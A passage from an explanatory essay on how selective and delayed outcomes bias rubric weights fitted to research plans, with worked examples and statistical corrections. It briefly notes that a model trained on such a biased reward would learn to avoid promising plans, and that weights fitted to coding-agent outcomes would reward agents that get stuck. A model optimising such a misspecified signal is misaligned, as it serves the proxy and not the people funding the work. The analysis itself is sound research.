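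Item A has no effect on success, but it doubles the share of successes that resolve, so its estimated odds ratio is 2 instead of 1. Item B triples the odds of success but cuts the share of successes that resolve to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, so its estimated odds ratio is 3 × ¼ = 0.75. The regression therefore gives A a positive weight and B a negative one, even though B is the only item that improves the odds of success.

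The usual output would not show the problem. The 95% intervals are 1.4 to 2.8 for A and 0.5 to 1.1 for B, and neither contains the true value. Using ten times as many plans would narrow the intervals but would not correct the bias in the estimates.

The auditor can see that plans with item B resolve less often. So far, 45% of plans with B alone and 50% of plans with both items have resolved, compared with 70% and 80% in the two groups without B. This difference is a reason for suspicion, but resolution rates are as poor a guide to the distortion here as they were for a single score. Bartlett and colleagues recommend such checks but warn that the checks can't show why outcomes are missing.

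### Why a held-out test doesn't catch the error

Developers usually check fitted weights with a held-out test. They fit the weights to part of the data and see how well the result predicts the rest. This can reveal overfitting, where the weights pick up chance patterns in the data, but it can't reveal selection, because the held-out data also includes only plans that resolved.

A random fifth of the 980 resolved plans will, on average, have the same success rates as the other four-fifths. The fitted weights give forecasts of 14.3%, 25%, 11.1% and 20% for the four groups, and the held-out plans will succeed at about those rates, so the forecasts will look almost perfectly calibrated.

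The test also ranks sets of weights in the wrong order. This table compares the fitted weights with equal weights and the true weights, using the area under the curve (AUC).

| | AUC on held-out resolved plans | AUC on all 1,600 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights (A 0.69, B −0.29) | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Equal weights | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| True weights (A 0, B 1.10) | 0.47 | 0.63 |

A developer who trusted the first column would reject the true weights as worse than guessing and keep the fitted weights, which do worse than guessing across all plans.

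Suppose a funder then uses the fitted weights to pick 400 plans from a similar batch. The weights rank plans with early milestones and no long-run payoff highest, and 25% of those plans succeed, giving 100 successes. Picking at random would have given 150, since the average success rate across all 1,600 plans is 37.5%, and picking plans with item B would have given 200. The funder is unlikely to notice, because the success rate eventually observed matches the 25% forecast from the weights.

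The errors are largest among the plans that haven't resolved. Of the 220 unresolved plans with only B, 180 (82%) will succeed, but the fitted weights give them an 11% chance. A hybrid reward uses the rubric score for unresolved plans, so a model trained on it would learn to avoid the kind of plan most likely to work.

### Held-out tests in lending

Lenders have the same problem. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it fits and tests its scoring models on past borrowers. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) examined how such a model performs on the full range of applicants.

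In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on accepted loans put the default rate at 1.4% among the applicants the model would approve. In a representative sample of applicants, the rate was 21%. A second model, also trained on the outcomes of rejected applicants, chose loans with a default rate about six percentage points lower. When they approximated each model with a weighted total, the weights differed.

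Acceptance in this simulation depended only on information the models had, so the outcomes were missing at random. A correctly specified logistic regression would have found the right weights. The simulated lender used a more flexible method based on decision trees, which can't extrapolate to kinds of applicants it has never accepted. So if some kinds of plan never resolve, the rubric weights can be wrong even when resolution doesn't depend on the outcome.

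Kozodoi and colleagues also had data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have turned down. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it had accepted in the usual way. Estimates of a model's AUC based on accepted loans were typically off by 0.12, a large error when the actual AUC was about 0.80.

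This is good evidence that a held-out test on selected cases can be badly wrong in practice, but it doesn't show that plan rubrics have errors of the same size. Monedo's selection came from its decisions about whom to lend to, while early resolution would distort a rubric's weights even if somebody carried out every plan.

### The OpenHands critic

The closest real case to a rubric fitted to sparse outcomes comes from software. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on records from OpenHands, a platform for AI agents that write code at a user's request. The critic is a model that reads what an agent did and predicts whether the work succeeded.

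The critic scores work an agent has already done, so it has much more information than a grader who reads a plan. It also has no explicit rubric weights. Instead, it learns to predict the rubric items alongside success. But the project fits a rubric-based score to whichever outcomes are available, as a developer of a plan rubric would have to.

Wang and colleagues divided conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declares the task finished. They used OpenAI's o3 model to mark each segment on 24 items, without giving it the outcome. Thirteen items describe problems with the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request. Nine describe how the user responded, and two cover technical faults.

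The two measures of success were whether the project accepted the pull request (a proposal to change the project's code) and code survival, the share of a segment's code that remained in the final merged version. Only 9,750 segments (6%) had a label for acceptance, and only 5,349 (4%) had one for code survival.

Wang and colleagues compared the success rates of segments with and without each problem. They did the same for two benchmarks, SWE-bench and SWE-Gym, where automatic tests decide whether the code works and every attempt gets a result. The table gives the difference in percentage points for some items.

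| Problem | Real use | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the user's intention | −5 | −25 | −16 |
| Insufficient testing | −1 | −21 | −14 |
| Incomplete implementation | +1 | −21 | −21 |
| Repeated the same failed action | +6 | −20 | −19 |
| Added things nobody asked for | +4 | −2 | −5 |

On the benchmarks, unfinished code and insufficient testing are associated with far more failures. In real use they make almost no measurable difference, and agents that got stuck repeating a failed action did six points better than agents that didn't. The effect of getting stuck is statistically significant in all three columns, but its sign is not the same in all of them. Rubric weights fitted to the real outcomes would therefore reward getting stuck.

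Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker effects in real use to noisy labels and to the difficulty of deciding which segment deserves credit for a result. Noise is a good explanation for effects near zero, but random label errors don't normally reverse an effect, so the positive figures probably need another explanation.

### Which segments get a label

Selection is one possible source of distortion in the rubric weights. A segment gets a code-survival label only if it produces a commit (a saved set of changes) that belongs to a pull request and that Wang and colleagues can trace back to the segment. They left a segment unlabelled if the evidence was ambiguous. This avoids crediting the wrong segment, but it also means that whether a segment gets a label depends on how the work went. If an agent's code is obviously broken, the user may throw it away before anyone commits it, so that failure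 never enters the data.

Selective labelling could make getting stuck look helpful. Suppose 70% of segments succeed when the agent doesn't get stuck and 50% when it does, and 5% of segments normally get a label. If users discard most of the failures in which the agent got stuck, so that only 1.5% of such failures get a label, then 77% of the labelled segments in which the agent got stuck will be successes. Getting stuck will appear to raise the success rate by seven points when it actually lowers it by 20.

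These figures are invented, and Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation. Other explanations are possible. Agents may get stuck more often on long tasks, where users stay involved and rescue the work. Whether code survives is also a different standard from whether it passes tests. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to find out what happened to a random sample of the unlabelled segments.

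The labels also reflect more than code quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 717 pull requests by AI agents. Only 35.7% of the rejected ones showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were rejected because of constraints in the project's workflow, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Among the merged ones, 15.4% had needed feedback or direct changes from a reviewer, so acceptance wasn't always due to the agent alone.

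Some rejections involve no judgement of the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests by cause, and the largest group closed without meaningful human review. One reviewer who did respond wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs." Such data might give a rubric item for small changes a high weight because reviewers are busy. Other pull requests have no verdict yet. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) examined 8,106 attempted fixes and had to count "still open" as a third category alongside merged and closed.

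Unlike missing outcomes, mislabelled ones would remain a problem even if every segment had a label. Wang and colleagues prefer code survival partly because they suspect that reviewers' availability affects it less.

### How well the critic predicts

Wang and colleagues trained several versions of the critic and tested each on the measure of success it had learned to predict. The AUCs were:

| Training data | Pull request merged | Code survival |
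|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| With real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| With real outcomes and rubric items | 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 or 0.69 |

In the first row, critics trained only on benchmarks predicted real outcomes no better than chance. This is fairly convincing evidence that predicting test results is different from predicting what people do with the code.

The comparison between the two measures is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues conclude from AUCs of 0.69 and 0.58 that code survival is the better training signal. Without the rubric items, the AUCs are nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. The three figures in the last cell come from different ways of turning survival into a target. Only the strictest, which counts a segment as a success if all its code survived, beats the version without a rubric. The AUCs in each column are also for a different outcome, so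 a higher AUC may just mean that the outcome is easier to predict.

All these tests used held-out segments that had outcome labels. The AUC of 0.69 therefore applies to the 4% of segments with a survival label, and the critic's accuracy on the rest is unknown. Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose training examples from the full dataset, most of which had no survival label. A coding model trained on its choices solved 47.8% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 46.6% before training and 46.2% after training on random segments. The improvement over the original model is six tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. Training on segments whose code had all survived raised the score to 50.4%, although part of that gain may come from using segments that led to a commit, rather than from whether the code survived.

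The best evidence for the critic comes from a test with complete outcomes. On 148 SWE-bench tasks where some of eight attempts passed and others failed, the attempt that the strictest survival critic scored highest passed 73.8% of the time. A random attempt passed 57.9% of the time, and the attempt chosen by a critic trained without the rubric passed 63.6% of the time. Rubric items therefore seem to help a critic learn from scarce outcomes, at least when the goal is to pass tests. It is less clear whether they help it identify work that users will keep, since adding them lowered the AUC in three of the four versions.

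### When the weights shape the next plans

Evaluators usually go on to use the fitted weights to score new plans. Applicants then learn what scores well, and a language model trained on the rubric learns it faster. This changes the next batch of plans and the outcomes that resolve in time for the next fit.

Suppose planners respond to the fitted weights from the example, and next year all 1,600 plans have early milestones and none aims at a long-run payoff. The true success rate falls from 37.5% to 25%, but the developer can't see this. The developer instead sees the share of outcomes that resolve by the audit date rise from 61% to 80%, and the success rate among resolved plans rise from 18% to 25%. The data also no longer include any plans with item B, so no later fit can correct its weight.

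A milder response is harder to recognise. If 1,000 of next year's plans have A only and 200 have each of the other combinations, a new regression will again give odds ratios of 2.0 and 0.75, because the resolution rates haven't changed. The developer might take this for independent confirmation, but the same bias caused the same error both times.

The weights can also become even less accurate. Because outcomes now arrive sooner, the developer may hold audits earlier. If earlier audits halve the share of item B's successes that resolve in time and leave the other resolution rates unchanged, B's odds ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.38, which gives planners even more reason to avoid B.

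Researchers study such loops under the name "performative prediction", meaning prediction that affects what it predicts. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analysed what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that its previous version helped to produce. They proved that, under some conditions on how the developer measures errors, retraining converges to a stable model if the data don't respond too strongly to the model. A stable model already fits the data it produces, so retraining no longer changes it.

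That proof assumes that the developer sees every outcome. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) drop this assumption in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In their setup, a model scores each case, only cases above a threshold go ahead, and the developer retrains only on the outcomes of those cases. They prove that one round of retraining can then put the model as far from the correct answer as its settings allow, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model.

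The proof uses a simple example in which every case succeeds, but only 10% of cases have a certain feature. The model has one weight, between zero and some maximum, and no baseline success rate. A higher weight raises its forecast for cases with the feature and lowers it for the rest. When the model is trained on all the outcomes, the best weight is zero, because any higher value makes the forecasts worse for the other 90%. But once the weight is above zero, only cases with the feature are selected. They all succeed, so retraining on them pushes the weight to its maximum.

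Few developers would use a model without a baseline, so the example proves that the worst case is possible but doesn't show that it is common. Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender whose model's predictions changed applicants' credit scores. The lender retrained the model 400 times, with 100,000 applicants in each round. Retraining only on accepted applicants left the model further from the stable solution than did a method that allowed for the worst outcomes among rejected applicants. Reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference, so a developer can't count on old records to fix the problem.

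In both the proof and the simulation, whether an outcome is visible depends only on the model's score, as when a funder adopts every plan above a cutoff. Neither covers early resolution, where visibility depends on the outcome itself.

There is also a more optimistic result about retraining. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average outcome for a case is α times its real quality plus β times the model's last prediction. A video site is one example, because people watch a video partly for its quality and partly because the site predicted that they would and promoted it. The developer retrains with a penalty δ on large predictions, which gives:

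new prediction = (α × quality + β × last prediction) / (1 + δ)

If β is 2, each prediction changes the outcome by twice its own size, and without a penalty the predictions grow forever. With a penalty of 2, their distance from their final values shrinks by a third each round. After ten rounds, less than 2% of that distance is left and the predictions are proportional to quality, so even strong feedback doesn't have to ruin the ranking.

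The ranking is reliable only if feedback is equally strong for every case. Suppose two kinds of plan are equally good, but a high score attracts extra money only to the first (β = 0.5) and not to the second (β = 0). Without a penalty, the predictions for the first kind settle at twice those for the second.

Hardt also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing and that the developer sees representative outcomes for each. Neither assumption holds in the example with 1,600 plans once planners abandon item B. Even if planners kept using item B, retraining would settle on the success rates among resolved plans, because those rates stay the same from year to year as long as the timing does. Stable weights are therefore not evidence that the developer has found the right ones.

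## Statistical corrections and what each assumes

Statisticians can correct for missing outcomes in several ways, each of which requires an assumption about those outcomes. The right choice depends mainly on why the outcomes are missing. Most of the examples below use the same 1,600 plans as before. In those plans, early milestones (item A) don't affect the success rate, and a long-run payoff (item B) raises it from 25% to 50%. But a regression on the resolved plans gives A a positive weight and B a negative one.

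### Weighting the resolved plans

Inverse-probability weighting lets each resolved plan stand in for similar plans that haven't resolved. If one in ten plans of some kind has resolved, each of those counts ten times. Let π(X) be the probability that a plan with recorded characteristics X resolves by the audit date. Adding over all N plans:

estimated success rate = (1/N) × Σ R × Y / π(X)

An auditor can count plans in the same way when calculating an AUC or fitting a regression.

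The method works in the earlier example of a funder who carried out all 90 plans that passed a rubric and a random 11 of the 110 that failed it. Each of the 11 counts ten times, so their four successes become 40 and their seven failures become 70. The AUC rises from 0.56 to 0.65, its value among all 200 plans. But much of the result now depends on 11 plans, and one more success among them would have added ten to the estimated number of successes. The effective sample size of these 101 plans is only 34, by a standard formula that divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

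Weighting assumes that outcomes are missing at random given X, which isn't true of the 1,600 plans. Of the 400 plans with item B only, 180 have resolved, so each counts 2.22 times. Their 20 successes become 44 and their 160 failures become 356, but the estimated success rate is still 11.1%, when the true rate is 50%. Weighting also leaves the estimated success rates in the other three groups unchanged, because all resolved plans in a group get the same weight. Only the mix of groups changes, which moves the overall success rate from 18.4% to 17.6%, slightly further from the true 37.5%.

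Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, m(X), which predicts each plan's chance of success:

estimated success rate = (1/N) × Σ [ m(X) + R × (Y − m(X)) / π(X) ]

The first term is a prediction for every plan, and the second uses the resolved plans to correct it. In large samples the estimate is right if either m or π is right. Suppose m wrongly predicts a 50% success rate for the 110 plans that failed the rubric, which gives 55 successes. The 11 resolved plans had 1.5 fewer successes than predicted, and multiplying that shortfall by ten brings the total down to the correct 40. If m is right and π is wrong, the resolved plans show no shortfall, and the total is again 40.

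A doubly robust estimator needs only one of its two models to be correct, but this doesn't help when outcomes are missing not at random. For plans with B only, a model fitted to the resolved plans predicts 11.1%. Its errors average zero among the resolved plans, so the correction leaves the estimate at 11.1%.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, tested weighting on 10,459 home loans with known repayment. They simulated ten loan officers whose decisions depended partly on information outside the records, and hid the outcomes of the loans these officers rejected. Models trained with weights based on the recorded information predicted repayment about as accurately as models trained with no correction.

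Weighting also requires every kind of plan to have some chance of resolving. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that this requirement fails when experts always make the decision that hides the outcome. In the earlier example with unrecorded pilot results, the funder adopted no low-scoring plans that lacked pilot results. Recording the results would therefore not be enough, because no resolved plan could represent the low-scoring plans without them.

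The auditor would have to extrapolate from other kinds of plan. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, did this for rejected loan applicants and found that extrapolation could give smaller differences between demographic groups than reweighting. They compared fairness rather than accuracy, and their comparison also assumes that approval depended only on recorded information.

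### Modelling the time to resolution

If outcomes are missing because plans are still running, an auditor can keep those plans in the data as unfinished. Success and failure are then competing events, since whichever comes first rules out the other. The cumulative incidence of success is the share of all plans that have succeeded by a given time:

cumulative incidence = Σ (share of plans still running at the start of a year) × (share of those that succeed during that year)

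In the earlier example of drift, 60% of the high-scored plans eventually succeed. Suppose 500 of these plans started two years before the audit and another 500 started one year before. In their first year, 30 of the 1,000 succeed and 200 fail, which leaves 770 still running. Of these, only the 385 that started earlier have had a second year, in which 60 succeed and 60 fail. The cumulative incidence of success after two years is correctly calculated as 3% + 77% × 60/385, or 15%.

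Simpler calculations give the wrong two-year success rate. Counting only resolved plans gives 26%, and counting unfinished plans as failures gives 9%. A common mistake with time-to-event software is to treat failed plans as if the auditor had lost track of them, which gives 18% because it assumes they could still succeed.

The method assumes that newer plans will develop as older ones did, which is doubtful if better AI tools are speeding up the work. It also assumes that the audit date is the only reason a plan's outcome is unknown. If teams stop answering emails when a project goes badly, the estimated success rate will be too high.

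After two years, 15% of the plans have succeeded, 32% have failed and 53% are still running, so the eventual success rate could be anywhere from 15% to 68%. The only information in the records about how the remaining plans will end is that they hadn't ended after two years. Every rate in that range fits this fact equally well, so we can't use the records to favour the true 60% over 20% without a further assumption.

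Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, makes such an assumption. An advertiser sees a purchase when it happens, up to a month after showing the advertisement, but never receives a message that someone has decided not to buy. Chapelle's model has two parts: the probability p that a purchase eventually happens, and a delay that follows an exponential curve with an average of 1/λ. The probability of seeing no purchase after time t is:

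(1 − p) + p × exp(−λt)

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second those who will buy later. Fitting the model means finding, for each kind of case, the values of p and λ that make the observed purchases and silences most probable. A short silence is weak evidence of failure, while a long one counts almost as a failure. For example, if p is 40% and the average delay is a year, a year of silence lowers the chance of eventual success to 20%, and three years lower it to 3%.

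The model suits plans whose failures nobody reports, but its forecasts beyond the longest follow-up depend on the assumption that delays follow an exponential curve. If 20% of plans eventually succeed, with an average delay of one year, 12.6% succeed within a year. The same 12.6% succeed within a year if 60% eventually succeed with an average delay of 4.2 years. After six months the figures are 7.9% and 6.7%, too close for a few hundred plans to separate reliably. Someone auditing five-year plans can't find out which is right by waiting a month, as an advertiser can.

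Some advertising systems don't model the delay. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes recording each new case as a failure and adding a success if a purchase arrives later. A model trained this way on plans would learn from false failures for years.

### Comparing funders with different standards

Waiting doesn't help when the missing plans are ones nobody adopted. But another funder might have adopted a plan that one funder rejected, and an auditor can use that difference between funders if they receive plans at random.

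*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al.) calls its version of this idea contraction. Suppose each programme officer at a foundation receives 100 proposals at random. The most generous officer adopts 60 and a strict one adopts 30. The auditor takes the generous officer's 60 adopted proposals and removes the 30 with the lowest rubric scores. If 8 of the remaining 30 failed, compared with 12 of the strict officer's 30, the rubric did better at the same adoption rate. The auditor doesn't have to guess any outcomes, and it doesn't matter what unrecorded information the officers used.

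However, this compares the strict officer with a combination of the generous officer and the rubric. A plan that the generous officer rejected stays excluded even if it has the highest score, so contraction can't show whether the rubric would have found good plans that everyone missed. It also can't test a policy of adopting more than 60% of plans. Random allocation is also unusual in research funding. Panels often specialise by field, and a panel that adopts more proposals may have received better ones.

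Chen and colleagues use the same differences to estimate the success rate among all plans. The officer's identity serves as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects adoption but has no other connection with success. Let D be 1 if the officer adopts the plan, and let Z identify the officer. Then:

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(D × Y, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

With two officers who each have the same number of proposals, this is the difference in their number of successes divided by the difference in their number of adopted plans.

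In the example with pilot results, half of the low-scoring plans had pilot results and a 70% chance of success, and the other half had a 30% chance, so the overall success rate was 50%. Suppose a strict officer adopts 60% of the plans with pilot results and 20% of those without, while a generous officer adopts 80% and 40%. If each reviews 100 low-scoring plans, the strict officer adopts 40 and has 24 successes, and the generous officer adopts 60 and has 34. Their success rates of 60% and 57% are both too high, but dividing the difference in successes by the difference in adoptions, (34 − 24)/(60 − 40), gives the correct 50%.

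The formula works here because the generous officer's 20 extra plans are a fair mix of plans with and without pilot results. If the generous officer instead adopted every plan with pilot results and 20% of the rest, 38 of the 60 adopted plans would succeed. The formula would then give 70%, which is the success rate of plans with pilot results. Chen and colleagues show that an exact answer requires an extra assumption. Roughly, the unrecorded information that affects success must be unrelated to how much the officers' adoption rates differ. They consider it too strong an assumption for many applications.

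Differences in skill cause even larger errors. In an example from *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, one judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable, while another finds 55% and 45% liable. If two programme officers differed in the same way at recognising successful plans, and 60% of plans would succeed, the better officer would adopt 59 of every 100 plans, of which 57 would succeed. The other would adopt 51, of which 33 would succeed. The formula would divide the difference in successes (24) by the difference in adoptions (8) and estimate a success rate of 300%.

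A wrong answer is harder for the auditor to notice when it is plausible than when it is impossible. In their loan experiment, Chen and colleagues got more accurate predictions from a version that estimates only a range for each success rate, even when the extra assumption held. They suggest that the exact formula did worse because its ratio is hard to estimate.

The method also fails if funders affect results in ways other than choosing plans. A generous officer might also give better advice, for example.

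### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a model for outcomes that go missing for unrecorded reasons. It doesn't need several funders, but it does need a variable Z that affects whether a plan resolves and not how well it does. The model has two equations:

a plan resolves if a + g × X + h × Z + v > 0

Y = b + w × X + e

Here Y is a graded outcome, such as the percentage by which a method reduces errors. Everything unrecorded that affects resolution goes into v, and everything unrecorded that affects the outcome goes into e. The model assumes that both follow bell curves and allows a correlation ρ between them. Among resolved plans, the average outcome is:

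b + w × X + ρ × σ × λ(c)

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of e, c is a + g × X + h × Z, and λ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c divided by the area under the curve to the left of c. λ(c) is 0.20 for plans with a 90% chance of resolving and 1.75 for plans with a 10% chance. A plan that resolves despite a low chance of doing so must be unusual in some way, and if what makes it unusual is related to success, its outcome is a poor guide to the outcomes of similar plans.

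The auditor first estimates every plan's chance of resolving, then calculates λ(c) and adds it to the regression as if it were another rubric item. If the model is right, this term accounts for selection and the rubric items get their true weights. Related models cover outcomes recorded only as success or failure.

Without Z, λ(c) would depend only on the rubric items, and it is almost a straight line over much of its range. It would then be hard to separate its effect from theirs in the regression, and the result would depend on the assumption of bell curves. A good Z is hard to find because most things that affect whether a plan resolves, such as team size, budget and deadlines, also affect how well it goes. The funder could create a Z by reminding a random half of the teams to report results they already have.

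### Early milestones

An auditor who can't wait for a final outcome can use an earlier one instead, such as whether a pilot study worked. Medical researchers call this a surrogate. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for surrogates in clinical trials: among patients with the same early result, the final outcome must be unrelated to the treatment. For a rubric, plans with the same pilot result must succeed equally often whether or not they pass an item. *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models* (2022) explains the usual test, which checks whether the treatment's effect on the final outcome disappears once the regression includes the surrogate. The test requires older cases with known final outcomes.

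Athey and colleagues combine several early results into a surrogate index. The auditor uses older plans to estimate the chance of final success for each combination of early results and recorded characteristics, then averages these chances over the new plans. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the index's three assumptions. The groups under comparison must be otherwise alike, Prentice's criterion must hold, and the link between early and final results must be the same in the old and new data.

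Suppose that among older plans, 60% of those with a successful pilot eventually succeeded, compared with 10% of the rest. Among new plans, the pilot succeeded for 60% of those with item A and 30% of those without it. The index forecasts success rates of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40% with A and 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25% without it. If plans with A do better in the pilot only because they set easier early targets, the true rate is 25% for both groups, and the index overestimates the success rate of plans with A by 15 percentage points. The team scores in Jang and Kaplan's study, which explained only early funding, look like a real example of this.

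Hidden causes can make the method fail even if every effect of an item passes through the pilot. A skilled team is more likely both to get good pilot results and to succeed later, so data from older plans make a good pilot look more valuable than it is. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), this leads to overestimates, and a change can even improve the early result while making the final one worse. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

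Reversals seem to be rare in at least one setting, experiments by online platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts at a workshop on these experiments, who largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The exceptions included changes to content quality. When Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after one month but lower after two years.

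This is only mildly reassuring for plans. Most of those comparisons used the same measure at both dates, and the "long run" was a few months. Sigerson and colleagues say that early measures are harder to find when the outcome is a rare, one-off event, and the success of a research plan is such an event. They conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

### Expert guesses

An expert's estimate of what would have happened can also stand in for a missing outcome. After a cardiac arrest, doctors often withdraw life support from comatose patients they don't expect to recover, and nobody learns whether those patients would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients, of whom 1,429 had no usable outcome because of such decisions or other medical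 crises. For each of the 1,429, three to five experts had estimated the chance of recovery with continued treatment.

Shen and colleagues considered weighting hard to justify here, because treatment decisions depended on the same judgements their model was meant to support, and perhaps on things doctors noticed only at the bedside. They trained models on known outcomes where available and on the average expert guess for the other patients. This is similar to a hybrid reward, with guesses in place of rubric scores. The table compares three of the models. The AUC and Brier score are for patients with known outcomes, and the last column is the average distance from the expert guesses for those without.

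| | AUC | Brier score | Distance from guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on guesses | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on guesses | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The AUCs are almost identical, but the forecasts are very different. Of the patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, so forecasting 68% for every patient would have given a Brier score of 0.218. Both models that used the guesses did worse, partly because another setting made poor outcomes count 8 and 32 times as much in training. The models also had only basic clinical information, so they probably couldn't always tell the two kinds of patient apart.

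The last column measures agreement with experts, not accuracy. If doctors withdraw treatment because they are too pessimistic about some patients, the experts who review those cases may be too. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from experts' past decisions wherever experts consistently decide alike, but warn that experts may agree because they share a mistake or a bias. The observed data alone can't rule this out.

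Wen and colleagues' test of competing AI research ideas showed that expert guesses about research plans can be poor. Guesses may be more accurate if experts also see progress reports, but an auditor should first check such guesses against the outcomes of resolved plans. The experts should not see the rubric scores, since guesses based on the scores would make the rubric look valid even if it were not.

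### Worst-case bounds

An auditor can also make no assumption about the missing outcomes and report the full range of possible success rates. The lowest possible rate assumes that every unresolved plan will fail, and the highest assumes that every one will succeed:

P(Y = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(R = 0)

The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and his *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains it to philosophers of science. The width of the range equals the share of missing outcomes. Collecting more plans doesn't narrow it, because the same share of the new outcomes will be missing.

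Of the 400 plans with item B only, 20 are resolved successes and 220 are unresolved, so the success rate is between 5% and 60%. Of the 400 with item A only, 80 are resolved successes and 80 are unresolved, so the rate is between 20% and 40%. Each range contains the true rate, which is 50% for B and 25% for A. But the ranges overlap, so we can't rank the two kinds of plan without an assumption about the unresolved ones.

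Critics usually complain that such ranges are too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up as too conservative. Manski replies that a precise answer is of little use if it depends on an assumption nobody has reason to believe. He considers the missing-at-random assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. The ranges above support him, since an analyst who made that assumption would have reported 11% for plans with B only.

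Wide ranges can still inform a decision. Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best choice. A funder who backs only plans with A could lose up to 40 percentage points of success, if plans with A succeed 20% of the time and plans with B 60%. Backing only plans with B could lose up to 35 points, if the rates are 40% for A and 5% for B. The rule therefore slightly favours B over A, and an even split reduces the largest possible loss to 20 points.

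### Narrowing the bounds

Knowing why outcomes are missing can narrow the range. Suppose a disk failure had erased the results of a random 60 of the 220 unresolved plans with B only. The auditor could leave out those 60, and the range for the other 340 would be 6% to 53%. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applied this idea to a study of HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing only because of careless data collection.

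Several funders with different standards also help. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose records put patients' survival rate at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If their patients are alike, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The same calculation would work for programme officers who are assigned proposals at random.

The most direct approach for early resolution is to state a limit on how much resolution rates can differ. With r₁ and r₀ again as the resolution rates of successes and failures in a group of plans:

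true odds of success = observed odds × r₀/r₁

If neither rate is more than G times the other, the true odds lie between the observed odds divided by G and the observed odds multiplied by G. The true rate must also stay within the worst-case range. For plans with B only, the observed odds are 20/160 = 0.125, so with G = 4 the true odds are at most 0.5, a success rate of 33%.

| Largest allowed ratio of resolution rates (G) | Success rate, A only | Success rate, B only |
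|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20–40% | 5–60% |
| 8 | 20–40% | 5–50% |
| 4 | 20–40% | 5–33% |
| 2 | 20–40% | 6–20% |
| 1.5 | 20–33% | 8–16% |
| 1 (missing at random) | 25% | 11% |

With a limit of 1.5, the auditor would wrongly conclude that plans with A succeed more often than plans with B. The true ratio for plans with B only is 8, because 80% of their failures have resolved but only 10% of their successes. Because a limit that is too tight can make the auditor confident in a wrong ranking, the limit needs a justification from outside the resolved data. This could come from earlier batches of plans that have fully resolved or from a random follow-up sample. A limit on direction, such as assuming that successes never resolve faster than failures, is often easier to defend. That assumption raises the lower ends of the two ranges to 25% and 11%.

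*Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) covers a family of similar methods, including Tan's marginal sensitivity model. In Tan's model, one number limits how far unrecorded factors can change the odds of selection. Setting it to 1 gives the same answer as ordinary weighting, and raising it widens the range towards Manski's.

An auditor can calculate how strong selection would have to be to explain a rubric weight. Item B's odds ratio among resolved plans is 0.75, so timing accounts for the entire negative weight if passing the item lowers r₁/r₀ by a quarter. A difference that small is plausible when the item is a long-run payoff, so the auditor shouldn't treat B as harmful. Timing would also account for all of item A's odds ratio of 2.0 if early milestones doubled r₁/r₀. That is a stronger effect, but it is the true one in this example.

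*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the bounds. Readers who reject an assumption can then use the wider bounds.

### Choosing a method for each kind of gap

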